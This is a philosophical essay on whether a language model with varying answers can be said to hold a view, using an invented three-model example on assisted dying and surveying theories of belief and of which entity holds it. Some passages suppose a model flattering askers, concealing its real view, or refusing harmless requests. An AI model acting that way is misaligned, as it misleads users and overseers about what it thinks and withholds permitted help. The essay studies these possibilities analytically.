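# What it means to say a language model holds a view when its answers vary

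## Why one answer does not show what a model thinks

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a passage will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People ask them contested questions, about abortion or taxes or assisted dying, and researchers ask the same questions in bulk to find out whether a model leans to one side. But a model may answer yes and then no to exactly the same words, and the proportion of yeses may shift when the question is reworded, asked by another person, or asked later in a conversation. One transcript is therefore not enough to support a claim such as "this model supports assisted dying", and it is not obvious what further evidence would be needed.

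### How an answer arises

A language model writes in tokens, which are small pieces of text. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character, and Anthropic's *Glossary* gives about 3.5 English characters per token for its model Claude. The model's network takes in all the text so far and scores every token in its vocabulary for how well it would fit next. The software turns the scores into probabilities, uses them to draw one token at random, and adds that token to the text. It then runs the network again for the next token, so an answer of three hundred tokens results from three hundred random draws.

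Temperature is the setting that makes the draw more or less spread out. Real Python, a site of programming tutorials, describes the mechanism: the software divides every score by the temperature before it turns the scores into probabilities. If *z_i* is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model has to answer in one word, and at a temperature of 1 it has a 0.70 chance of answering Yes and a 0.30 chance of answering No. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of Yes rises to about 0.84. At 2 it falls to about 0.60, and as the temperature approaches 0 it approaches 1. The network and the question are the same throughout. A figure like "70 per cent agreement" therefore depends partly on the temperature setting, and a model that always gives the same answer may do so only because it was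 run at a low temperature.

Even at temperature 0, a model's output can vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to rounding. Computers keep only so many digits, so the order of a sum matters. On a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The load on the server can therefore change which token scores highest. The company's engineers sent one request to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions, according to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026). The completions first differed at around the 103rd token. After the engineers made the order of the arithmetic independent of the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical.

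Tiny rounding errors can matter because they can change a token, and the network then continues from the changed text. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked who the British head of state is. It names Queen Elizabeth if it first writes that the current year is 2021, but King Charles if it happens to write 2024. To find such forks, where a single token changes the final answer, the researchers took a finished answer from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. At each token, they substituted others that had been reasonably probable and had the model continue from there many times. Some of the forks they found were at punctuation marks. On one trivia question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the probability suddenly shifted to a wrong answer,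 Mia Sara.

The probability a model assigns to its final word can overstate its confidence in the answer. The text before that word already nearly determines it, so the word looks almost certain even in a run that could easily have reached a different answer.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which adds many more random draws. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that one such piece of reasoning is not enough to interpret a model, since the same prompt could have led to many others. In one experiment, they gave Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, the résumé of a candidate for an IT job and asked whether to offer an interview, yes or no. They ran each prompt 100 times and kept eight that produced mixed answers, on which the model said yes 46 per cent of the time on average. Because they selected for mixed answers, this figure doesn't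 show how common such prompts are. The sentences the model happened to write in its reasoning affected its answer, and a no became much more likely when it described the candidate as overqualified.

Outsiders can no longer adjust much of this in the strongest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting and any request for token probabilities when reasoning is on, and they can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave out temperature, and they can't turn off Fable's reasoning either. Researchers outside these companies therefore have to ask a question many times and count how often each answer appears.

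### Where the probabilities come from

Developers set the probabilities by training the model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. After pretraining alone, it will continue a pamphlet for assisted dying about as readily as one against it. Post-training then gives the model the manner and values of an assistant. One widespread method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank two or more sample texts and the training, as Anthropic explains, pushes the model toward texts like the ones they ranked higher. If these people prefer even-handed answers on contested subjects, or prefer flattering answers, such answers become more probable.

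A system prompt is a set of instructions, usually from the company that deploys the model, that comes before the conversation. It is part of the network's input and does not change the network itself. A hospital and a campaign group could deploy the same network with different system prompts and get quite different mixes of answers to the same question.

### What makes the answers vary

A model's answer can change with the random draw, the wording, the answer format, the language, the asker, the role assigned to the model, and the earlier conversation. Only the random draw can change the answer while the input stays fixed. One answer drawn from the model for a fixed input is a *sample*, and a large number of samples shows the odds of each answer to that input. The other factors change the input, which can change the odds themselves. A *version* of a question is one way of asking it, with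 a particular wording, answer format, language and stated asker. Asking one version a thousand times gives an excellent estimate of the odds for that version but doesn't show how the model would answer another.

Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024) describes an early large test, by the computer scientist Jared Moore and colleagues, of whether models' answers change with wording and language. They asked several models 8,000 questions on 300 topics, paraphrased the questions, and translated them from English into Chinese, German and Japanese. The large models of the day, including GPT-4, were fairly consistent overall, sometimes more so than human participants. They were less consistent on more controversial topics, including euthanasia.

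Answer format matters because a forced choice, a question that allows only listed answers, hides any answer that isn't on the list. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) collected survey answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol using 640 *personas*, coherent characters with apparent beliefs and values of their own that a model takes on in a context. The survey had eight questions, each with two opposing positions. In one format, the model rated the two positions separately, and on seven of the eight questions more than 99 per cent of the personas gave both positions a rating of at least 1. A format that made each persona pick a side would have recorded nearly all of this agreement with both positions as support for only one.

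The asker can affect a model's answers without stating any allegiance. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT statements on topics where Republican and Democratic voters commonly differ, without naming a party or a country. ChatGPT's later responses depended on which set of statements it had received.

Researchers can also assign the political identity to the model itself. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) collected responses to controversial statements from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, first with no system prompt and then with a liberal and a conservative persona. Assigning personas does not always make the answers vary, though. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* gave GPT-6 Sol a set of American personas, and on three of five questions 97 to 100 per cent of them took the same side, while real Americans do not agree that closely.

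Earlier conversation can change a model's answer. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) isolated this effect by changing a single token. Each test conversation contained a yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, then an answer that Armstrong had written into the model's own turn, then a different question on the same topic. Armstrong compared the odds of a Yes to the second question after a planted Yes and after a planted No, for 3,600 pairs of questions in 22 models. The planted answer shifted the odds toward the same answer for some pairs and away from it for others, although the conversation contained no instruction to be consistent. When a researcher asks thirty survey questions in one long conversation, their order therefore affects the answers.

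### Positions, beliefs and values

"The model thinks assisted dying should be legal" can mean several things, and different evidence is relevant to each. A *position* is the side an answer takes, for example that the law should allow assisted dying. A *belief* is about what is true, for example whether legal safeguards protect frail patients from pressure by relatives. A *value* guides choices. A model that gave great weight to patients' control over their own deaths would presumably show it elsewhere too, such as in its advice to a hospital ethics committee or in which of two draft bills it recommended. *View* can serve as the general word for all of these.

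When a user asks a model for a debating speech, the position it argues is no evidence of what it believes. A model might also have accurate beliefs about how assisted dying laws work in Oregon and the Netherlands and still take no side on assisted dying. Measurements can also confuse a model's willingness to help with its moral judgment. In the open-ended part of *Persona Perspectives*, a second model graded Llama's responses to people who said they wanted to do something morally controversial, and the grading rules counted practical help as endorsement and refusal as a challenge. *Persona Perspectives* acknowledges that this is broader than a judgment of moral acceptability. A model may help with something it would call wrong if asked, or refuse to help with something it would call harmless because post-training has made refusal likely on that subject.

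### Three models that agree 70 times in 100

An invented example makes the problem easier to hold on to. Researchers ask three models whether assisted dying should be legal. They put the question to each model in ten versions and draw ten samples per version, which makes 100 answers per model. Each model agrees 70 times. (The counts are tidier than real ones, which would scatter a little.)

| | What differs between the ten versions | Agreement on each version | Total |
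|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Makes no difference to the result | 7 in 10 on every version | 70 in 100 |
| Model B | Only the wording | 10 in 10 on seven versions, 0 in 10 on three | 70 in 100 |
| Model C | Only who asks | 10 in 10 with seven askers, 0 in 10 with three | 70 in 100 |

Someone who asks any of these models once will probably get a yes and learn almost nothing about which model it is. Asking ten times with a single wording would be more informative for Model A but could be more misleading for Model B. A researcher who happened to use one of those three wordings would get ten noes in a row and report firm opposition.

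Moore told Stanford HAI that calling a person biased means expecting them to "act somewhat similarly in a variety of circumstances", and concluded that people should not ascribe such values to models that vary so much on controversial topics. Models B and C do badly by that standard. Model A is harder to judge, because its odds stay the same across all ten versions while its answers vary. If users came to the three models in the same proportions as the test versions, each model would tell 70 users in 100 that assisted dying should be legal. Somebody worried about political influence might care about that whether or not the model holds a view.

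Model A might be 70 per cent sure, in whatever sense a network can be sure, or it might have no view and just a habit of saying yes somewhat more often than no. Model B is harder to interpret without knowing how the three wordings differ from the other seven. If they use the word "killing", or leave out that the patient has asked to die, then perhaps they amount to a different question, and the model has a settled answer to each. If they differ only by a comma, that explanation fails. Model C might have a view that it withholds from three of its askers, or it might give every asker the answer that seems likely to please. Which of these would count as holding a view depends partly on what a belief is, and the 100 answers do not settle that.

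## Deciding what would count as holding a view

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and the main accounts lead to different conclusions about the three models. They disagree about whether the right pattern of behaviour is enough for belief, or whether something inside the believer must also produce that pattern. Nearly all of this work concerns belief in the narrow sense. It applies less directly to a question such as whether assisted dying should be legal, because people also dispute whether an answer to that question can be true in the way an answer about Oregon's statutes can.

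### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson developed the best-known versions of this view. An interpreter assumes that the system acts sensibly and looks for the beliefs and desires that best predict what it does. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that beliefs and desires are defined together. A system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. Interpretationists do not require the system to be conscious, or any particular neuron to correspond to a belief.

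Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, spell out what "explains well" means. The explanation should predict accurately in many circumstances that one can describe independently, and its predictions should be easy to work out. Explaining an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground is easy but useless, since nobody can tell when an apple has the desire except by watching it fall. Explaining why a friend buys coffee by the friend's desire for coffee is less accurate than atomic physics would be, but people can use it. It also predicts that the friend will want less coffee after several cups.

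Observers can be wrong about which explanation is good. If ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, fooled people for an hour, they might credit it with beliefs. But a lookup table would still explain ELIZA's replies, including its mistakes, better than beliefs would.

Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists can reasonably argue that language models have beliefs. Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks it to list facts about Lu. The model may answer that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. A full account of the network's weights and training data would explain this answer correctly, but nobody could use it to predict the answer. We can predict most of the answer at once if we assume the model believes that Lu is a professor of French history.

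The simplest hypothesis about the three invented models is that each believes assisted dying should be legal and says what it believes. This predicts a yes every time, so it is right about 70 of each model's 100 answers. An interpreter can do better for Models B and C. If the word "killing" distinguishes Model B's three odd wordings from the rest, the hypothesis that it favours helping a patient who asks to die and opposes killing predicts all 100 answers. If only a comma distinguishes them, a rule about commas also predicts all 100, but that rule is not a view. For Model C, the hypothesis that it wants to please and guesses what each asker hopes to hear could predict all 100 answers without attributing to it any view on assisted dying.

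Model A has the steadiest odds of the three models, but its individual answers are the hardest to predict. Whether it says yes or no doesn't depend on the wording or on who asks, so predictions based on either can't be right more than 70 times in 100.

Perhaps Model A is 70 per cent sure. A *credence* is a degree of belief, given as a number between 0 and 1. But someone with a credence of 0.7 who must answer yes or no, and wants to be right, should say yes every time. That gives a 0.7 chance of being right. Saying yes on only 70 per cent of occasions lowers the chance to

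$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

An interpreter who assumes that the model acts sensibly should therefore not expect a credence of 0.7 to produce 70 yeses in 100 answers. Treating the frequency of yeses as the model's credence is even harder to defend because lowering the temperature makes yeses more frequent, and it would be odd to conclude that a sampling setting had made the model surer.

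According to Millière and Buckner's survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street raise the same worry about temperature. They add that even exact token probabilities would not solve the problem. The probability that the next token is "Yes" is assigned to a piece of text, and they see no reliable way to convert it into a degree of confidence in what the text means.

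Interpretationists can tolerate some inconsistency. Nobody explains people's shivers or slips of the tongue by what they believe, but the rest of their behaviour still makes sense in terms of beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald say that if a model's answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, the hypothesis that it had beliefs about Lu would at some point predict too little to be worth keeping. If its answers were that inconsistent on every subject, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs.

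Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies that deserve more work. One is that each session with a model produces a separate agent with its own beliefs, which raises the question of which entity holds the view. Model A would then produce 70 supporters and 30 opponents who differ only by random draws. The other is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces the changing answers. That fits Model C much better than Model A, because wanting to please the same user is no reason to answer the same words differently.

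A hundred answers to one question are weak evidence on this account, since a good explanation must also predict behaviour in other situations. Goldstein and Levinstein find richer evidence in coding agents, which break a goal into steps, write and debug code, and revise the plan when a test fails. Beliefs about the state of the code explain this behaviour naturally. But the user supplies the goal, and training, the system prompt and instructions all shape what the agent does, with no clear order of priority. Even a very capable agent may have only a patchwork of tendencies instead of the values a person would have.

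### Belief as a profile of dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to do something when a condition holds, as salt tends to dissolve when put in water. For dispositionalists, believing something consists in having the right tendencies. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, uses the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. A person who believes this will tend to say so, go to the fridge when they want a beer, and offer one to a thirsty guest. They will also tend to feel surprised if they find none there, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. To believe is to match this profile closely enough, and in the respects that matter in the context. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, not even a feeling of agreement.

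A failure to match the profile is sometimes excusable. Joe may believe there is beer in his fridge but not offer any because he is stingy, or because speaking would set off a bomb. Such a failure is excusable when it is limited to a narrow range of circumstances and the rest of the profile is intact. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can state a general rule for telling excused failures from real ones.

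Sometimes a person matches half the profile and has no excuse for missing the other half. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010) describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equal intelligence compelling, and sincerely defends it. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of class. A good comment from a black student surprises her more than the same comment from a white student would, and the bias affects her grading. She may know all this about herself and want to change.

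Schwitzgebel treats the question of whether Juliet believes that the races are equally intelligent as an *in-between* case, in which it is not quite right to say either that she does or that she doesn't. A yes or no may be enough for a particular purpose. Someone predicting which side she will take in a debate can say yes, and a black student warning a friend about her class can say no. A careful general description has to list what she does in different circumstances.

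Other philosophers want a definite verdict on cases like this. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler base theirs on the person's considered judgment, so on their view Juliet believes in equality. Gendler classes her automatic reactions as a different kind of state, called *alief*. David Hunter bases his verdict on the person's behaviour. Darrell Rowbottom argues that the person switches between two beliefs, and Brie Gertler that the person holds both at once. Schwitzgebel objects to Zimmerman and Gendler that our praise and blame are also split. We can praise Juliet for how she weighs the evidence, but we would not praise her for deep egalitarian convictions.

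Model B fits this account fairly well, at least if someone can say what the three wordings have in common. Schwitzgebel gives the example of Villia, who is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. Calling her honest is misleading unless we add the exception. The description "Model B answers yes unless the question mentions killing" likewise includes the exception.

Whether Model C holds the view depends on whether it has an excuse for the answers that don't fit. Joe's silence in front of a bomb doesn't count against his belief, and a model that holds back its view from three particular askers might have an excuse too. But "it was trying to please" can excuse any answer, and Schwitzgebel insists on limits to excuses, because without them one could attribute any belief to anybody.

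Model A is a stranger in-between case, since it has a partial tendency to say yes in every circumstance tested. But the 70 per cent does not measure how far it believes. Schwitzgebel points out that in-between cases differ along many dimensions, which is one reason a single number often describes them badly. The 100 answers also test only one item in a long profile, which is what the model says when someone asks it directly. And if language models have no experiences, they cannot match the part of the profile that concerns feelings such as surprise. How much that counts against them depends on how central one takes those feelings to be.

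In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) object that a belief does not dispose anyone to do anything until it combines with other states of mind. Most people who believed a cup contained hemlock would refuse to drink from it, but Socrates believed it and drank. Someone who wakes at half past six and knows the time may jump out of bed or go back to sleep, depending on whether they have a train to catch. It is hard to name any behaviour typical of a belief about where Napoleon died, beyond giving the answer when asked. Moore and Botterill conclude that beliefs partly cause dispositions, and that dispositions are evidence of beliefs rather than what beliefs consist in. They compare defining a belief by its typical effects to defining the distance between two places by how long various means of transport take to cover it.

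They also deny that in-between cases favour Schwitzgebel, since such cases can have several different causes. In one of their examples, someone can't recall the name of an old university friend, Konstantin, but can recognise it in a multiple-choice list. The person still has the memory but fails to access it. Antonio feels sure of a higher power in church but does not defend religion in debates, and they explain this by saying that he has conflicting beliefs, which different settings bring out. Their version of Juliet says that all races are equally beautiful but responds otherwise, and they suggest that her conscious belief is in tension with information that operates unconsciously.

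This part of the objection seems right to me as a point about explanation, and it matters for Model B. If the model has a stored view that three wordings fail to bring up, the problem is access, and a hint in the question might restore it. If it has two conflicting views, a hint might only favour one of them. A dispositionalist can describe both cases accurately, but the description alone does not show which case applies to Model B.

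### Belief as a state inside the system

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a belief is an internal state with a certain content and role. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists the usual requirements: the state carries information, it can cause behaviour, its content can be true or false, and it plays the right role in the system.

Millière and Buckner use an example from grammar to show how researchers can test for a representation. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", not "cabinet". Researchers first check whether they can tell from the network's activity that the subject is plural. Then they remove that information and see whether the model starts to get its verbs wrong. If it does, the network was using the information, not just containing it.

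A representation must also be able to be wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and sometimes to bees. We need a reason to say that it represents flies and is mistaken about the bees, rather than that it correctly represents "fly or bee". A common answer is that this depends on what evolution selected the state to do or, in a neural network, what training selected it to do.

Even a genuine representation may not be a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that belief has a distinctive standard of correctness, which is truth, so a false belief is defective. Post-training may select some internal states because they lead to accurate answers and others because they lead to answers that people like. If a model says yes to a question about assisted dying, the state behind that answer could track what raters approve of. It would then meet the standard it was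 selected for whenever raters approved, whether or not the answer was true. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed criteria for recognising belief-like states, including that the states are accurate and that the model actually uses them.

On this account, Model A's view is separate from the spread of its answers. If it answers in one word, the network goes through the same activity each time it receives the same question, apart from tiny rounding differences, and the software randomly picks the answer only afterwards. For each version of the question, the seven yeses and three noes therefore come from the same internal state. If that state is a belief, the model has it on all ten occasions, including the three when it says no. But if the model writes out its reasoning first, differences in that reasoning put the network into different states before the final word.

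Model B might have one state that three wordings fail to activate, or two states in conflict. Model C might represent both an answer to the question and what the asker wants to hear, but only the second might affect what it says. It could then oppose assisted dying while telling seven in ten askers that it should be legal. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the similar possibility that unstable answers are evidence of lying rather than of a lack of belief.

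Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists have the easier task in the long run, because researchers can inspect a network far more fully than a brain. That helps companies that own models and anyone studying a model with public weights, but not outsiders who can only send questions to a chatbot. Instability also remains a problem for those with access, because an internal state that does not guide behaviour steadily across different prompts may not count as a belief.

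### Quasi-belief

David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes a way to use the interpretationist test without first settling what belief is. A system has a *quasi-belief* that something is so if one can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, stresses that this is a stipulated definition, not a theory. Interpretationists say that meeting the test is what belief is, whereas attributing a quasi-belief to a system means only that it meets the test, and leaves open whether it also has real beliefs.

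The term "quasi-belief" is useful when the dispute about real belief would delay answering a practical question. A programmer can ask whether a model quasi-believes it is writing code for Linux or for Windows, and the answer will help predict which library the model calls. However, saying that "models have only quasi-beliefs" misuses the term, because it denies that models have real beliefs, and the definition doesn't support that claim.

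Unstable behaviour counts against quasi-belief in the same way that it counts against belief on the interpretationist account. Chalmers replies that a core of consistency is enough to attribute many quasi-beliefs to a model, even if it has none in the areas where it is inconsistent. This helps little with the three models, because assisted dying may be one of those areas. Model B may have two quasi-beliefs about two questions. Model C may have quasi-beliefs about the people asking and a quasi-desire to please them. Whether Model A has a quasi-belief about assisted dying depends on what else it does.

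### Reasons to deny that there is a view

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of a model's beliefs, regardless of how much its answers vary. Shanahan (2022) warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" make these systems seem more like people than they are. A bare language model gives the probabilities of possible continuations of a text, which is different from saying how the world is.

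Readers took this as a claim that language models are nothing more than word predictors, and Shanahan (2024) corrected them in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. The bare model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot. Shanahan ties belief to behaviour and argues that the word becomes more appropriate as these systems become more sophisticated. It fits a simple chatbot better than the bare model, but still needs caveats. If researchers put their questions to Models A, B and C through a chat service, they were not testing bare models.

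Fictionalists compare talk of a chatbot's beliefs to talk about characters in a story. In Mallory's account (*Fictionalism about Chatbots*, 2023), users engage in make-believe. People can say that Sherlock Holmes believes the butler is lying without thinking that Holmes exists, and a user can likewise find it helpful to pretend that a chatbot has opinions. In closely related role-play accounts, the model produces a character's lines, and a different prompt may call up a different character. Model C could then be playing one character for seven askers and another for three.

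Dung and Thormann (2026), writing about role-play, describe an opposing camp of *inflationists*, who hold that mental states are key to explaining what language models can do. A commenter on the Substack page pauldfr, apparently Simon Goldstein, argues that much talk of role-play comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs for the whole model. The commenter recommends attributing beliefs to individual agents, roughly one for each conversation.

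Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue more radically, in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, that a model's outputs have no literal meaning, because the model would need certain kinds of intentions that it cannot plausibly have. If that is right, the 70 yeses only look like answers, and counting them does not count answers the model has given.

Lederman and Mahowald give a reason to doubt that intentions are necessary. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare even if the page blew into the copier by accident, because the copied words are causally connected in the right way to an author who meant something by them. They argue that a model's new sentences can inherit meaning from human writing in a similar way, provided that the model is also sensitive to what makes whole sentences intelligible. Invented names are harder to explain this way, because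 if a model makes up the name "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, no earlier text used that name for him. The easiest explanation is that the model intended to refer to him, which is some evidence that models have intentions.

Even if a model's outputs were meaningless, that would not prove it has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine somebody who knows no French reading French sentences aloud from a phonetic script. One can doubt whether the sentences mean anything when that person says them, but the person certainly has beliefs. If a model's outputs were similarly meaningless, researchers could not treat its "yes" answers as testimony about its beliefs and would need other evidence.

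Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start instead from the claim that language models answer questions. As Millière and Buckner summarise the argument, people reliably recognise when someone has answered a question, and language models meet the same everyday standard. Answering makes sense as an act only if whoever answers has beliefs and intentions, so anyone who accepts that models answer questions has reason to accept that they have beliefs and intentions too. The argument's weak point is the everyday standard, which ELIZA might also have met. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a model has some beliefs, not which ones. It doesn't settle, for example, what Model A believes about assisted dying when 30 of its 100 answers to that question are no.

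Others argue that we don't need to attribute beliefs to a model to explain its answers, since it is only predicting the next token. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply that two explanations of the same behaviour need not compete. For example, neural activity and a desire for coffee can both explain why someone reached for a cup. "It predicts the next token" also fits every possible output equally well, so it doesn't help us foresee what a model will do.

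They describe a minimal kind of belief, which they call *F-belief* after Fodor: an internal state with the right content and the right causal role, but perhaps without the self-awareness or emotion that accompany human belief. If a model has such a state, they think a speaker can legitimately say that it believes something, provided the speaker makes clear which sense of belief they mean. Unlike a quasi-belief, an F-belief depends on what is inside the system, so even a hundred answers could not establish that a model has one.

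### Inconsistency in models and in people

One argument that language models lack beliefs doesn't depend on a theory of meaning. If a model believed something, it would say so reliably, but it doesn't, so it has no such belief. Grzankowski and colleagues call the general pattern the *robustness strategy*. They compare it to the reasoning of a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other people's. The tutor reasonably begins to suspect that the student memorised the answers.

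Failures can have other causes, though. Language models have had trouble counting the letter *r* in "strawberry", and Grzankowski and colleagues attribute this to the way text is split into tokens. The network may receive the word as three chunks rather than as separate letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. They also point to errors that people make. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although it was Noah's ark. People also judge a combination of two events more probable than one of the events alone, and nobody concludes from this that they cannot reason about probability.

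Human opinions are unstable too. Juliet's words and reactions conflict, and Antonio's faith comes and goes with his surroundings. In the test by Jared Moore and colleagues, large models were sometimes more consistent than the human participants. So inconsistency alone can't show that a model has no beliefs, unless we are prepared to say that inconsistent people have none either.

The comparison between people and language models is limited because the case for having beliefs at all rests on different evidence. For a person, the evidence is a lifetime of behaviour, a body like ours, and the analogy with our own minds, so a few contradictory answers barely weaken the case. For a language model, most of the evidence is the coherence of its text, so incoherent answers weaken the case more.

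People also have a chance to repair their contradictions. Moore and Botterill note that rational people feel pressure to resolve an inconsistency once it becomes obvious to them. Someone asked the same question 100 times in an afternoon would remember the earlier answers and would probably stick to one. Model A gives each of its 100 answers in a separate run, without access to the others, so its failure to resolve the conflict is not the same kind of failure as a person's. For the same reason, it has not shown the commitment that a person shows by standing by an answer. A fairer comparison would be to show the model two of its conflicting answers and ask it to choose.

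The causes may also differ between models and people. A model's temperature setting can change how often it contradicts itself without changing the network, and no known part of a person works like that. Because models learn from human writing, they may reproduce human errors without sharing what causes them in people, so similar errors are weak evidence of similar minds.

It is unclear how much inconsistency is too much. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a catastrophic enough pattern of errors would be strong evidence against a mental state, but they give no threshold and expect most real cases to be harder. It helps to limit the conclusion to the topic tested. Model A's 30 noes in 100 answers are a reason to doubt that it has a settled view on assisted dying, and most people would draw the same conclusion about a person who answered that way. They are a poor reason to deny that it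 has any beliefs, since it may answer consistently about the capital of France.

### What the tally leaves open

A researcher who knows only that a model answered yes 70 times out of 100 can't tell, under any of these accounts, whether it holds the view. The table lists what else the researcher would need to find out.

| Account | When a model holds the view | What the tally does not show |
|---|---|---|
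| Interpretationism | The view explains its behaviour better than rival explanations do | Whether the view predicts other answers and choices, and whether a wish to please predicts them better |
| Dispositionalism | It matches enough of the profile of someone with the view | How it advises, draws conclusions and responds to challenge, and whether its noes have an excuse |
| Representationalism | An internal state has the right content and does the work of a belief | Whether the network has such a state, and whether changing it changes the answers |
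| Quasi-belief | It passes the interpretationist test, whether or not the belief is real | The same as for interpretationism |
| Fiction and role-play | Only a character holds it, within the make-believe | Which character produced each answer, and whether that character is consistent |
| Meaningless outputs | Its yeses cannot express a view | Whether it has the intentions that meaning requires |

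## Deciding which entity the view belongs to

Someone who says yes on Monday and no on Tuesday has changed their mind or contradicted themselves, whereas two people who give those answers disagree with each other. When Model C tells one user that assisted dying should be legal and another that it should not, it is unclear which case applies, because "the model" can refer to several things. It may mean the trained weights, the machines that run them, the program as it runs in one conversation, or the character that users seem to be talking to. If the two answers come from different holders, each holder may be consistent.

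*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) calls this the *individuation problem*. Even someone who treats a model's mind as a useful fiction has to decide which outputs belong to the same fictional mind. The table shows how many holders Model C's answers could have, assuming that the researchers opened a new conversation for each answer.

| Candidate | What it is | Holders behind Model C's 100 answers |
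|---|---|---|
| The weights | The numbers that training sets, the same in every conversation | 1 |
| The hardware | The particular chips that run the network | However many did the work |
| The conversation instance | The model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever chips | 100 |
| The thread | The series of instances that share one conversation, even if the model changes | 100 |
| The persona within a conversation | A stretch of one conversation with one character | 100 |
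| The persona across conversations | One character, wherever the same model takes it on | 1, or more if the askers bring out different characters |

Three of the candidates give the same count only because each conversation contains a single short answer. Their counts can differ in longer conversations, where the company's software may switch models or the character may change.

### The weights and the hardware

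Headlines about what a model thinks usually refer to its weights. The same weights answer every user, so if a view belonged to them, we would know what to expect in any conversation. Congdon thinks only a few preferences, such as the Claude models' support for animal welfare, extend across a whole model.

Beckmann and Butlin report three objections from Chalmers to identifying the entity with the weights. A model in this sense is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere. It also stays the same throughout a conversation, while whatever we talk to takes in what we tell it. Even when the model is running, it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent description of its character fits.

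Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman use interpretationism to develop the last objection. They look for entities whose behaviour we can predict from a coherent, fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. The weights fail this test because they can produce the behaviour of a careful physician in one conversation and that of a paranoid conspiracy theorist in the next. Goldstein and Lederman attribute beliefs and desires to instances instead. They predict that an instance will tend to be helpful, honest and harmless, and will pursue whatever goals its prompt specifies.

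This is a good objection to attributing a whole psychology to the weights, but a weaker one to attributing a view on a single topic. If a model gave the same answer about assisted dying in every conversation, attributing that view to the weights would predict its answers well, even if its answers on other topics were erratic. Attributing support for assisted dying to Model C's weights, however, would wrongly predict its answers to three askers in ten. Its weights seem instead to have a tendency to fit the answer to the asker.

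The hardware seems a poor candidate for holding the view, although it is physical and its state changes as it works. Data centres in New York, Texas and California may each process a different message of the same conversation, and a single chip can work on many conversations at once. A server that handled two of Model C's askers could therefore hold both views, and rerouting the traffic would change which server held which. Hardware may matter more to consciousness than to views. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks only physical implementations and single steps of processing are plausible candidates for being conscious.

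### One conversation as the holder

The philosopher Derek Shiller recommends starting with the pattern of activity, then looking for the hardware that carries it. A forum post, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, reports that Chalmers compares a conversation instance to the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Both are virtual objects. The cart depends on machines in many places, but it is real enough that shoppers can put things in it and find them there later.

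Chalmers sets five requirements for whatever we are talking to:

- *Interactivity*: it really processes the inputs and produces the outputs.
- *Persistence*: it lasts through the conversation.
- *Coherence*: its apparent beliefs and desires fit together.
- *Faithfulness*: the beliefs and desires that a theory attributes to it are the ones it appears to have.
- *Unity*: it is a single system.

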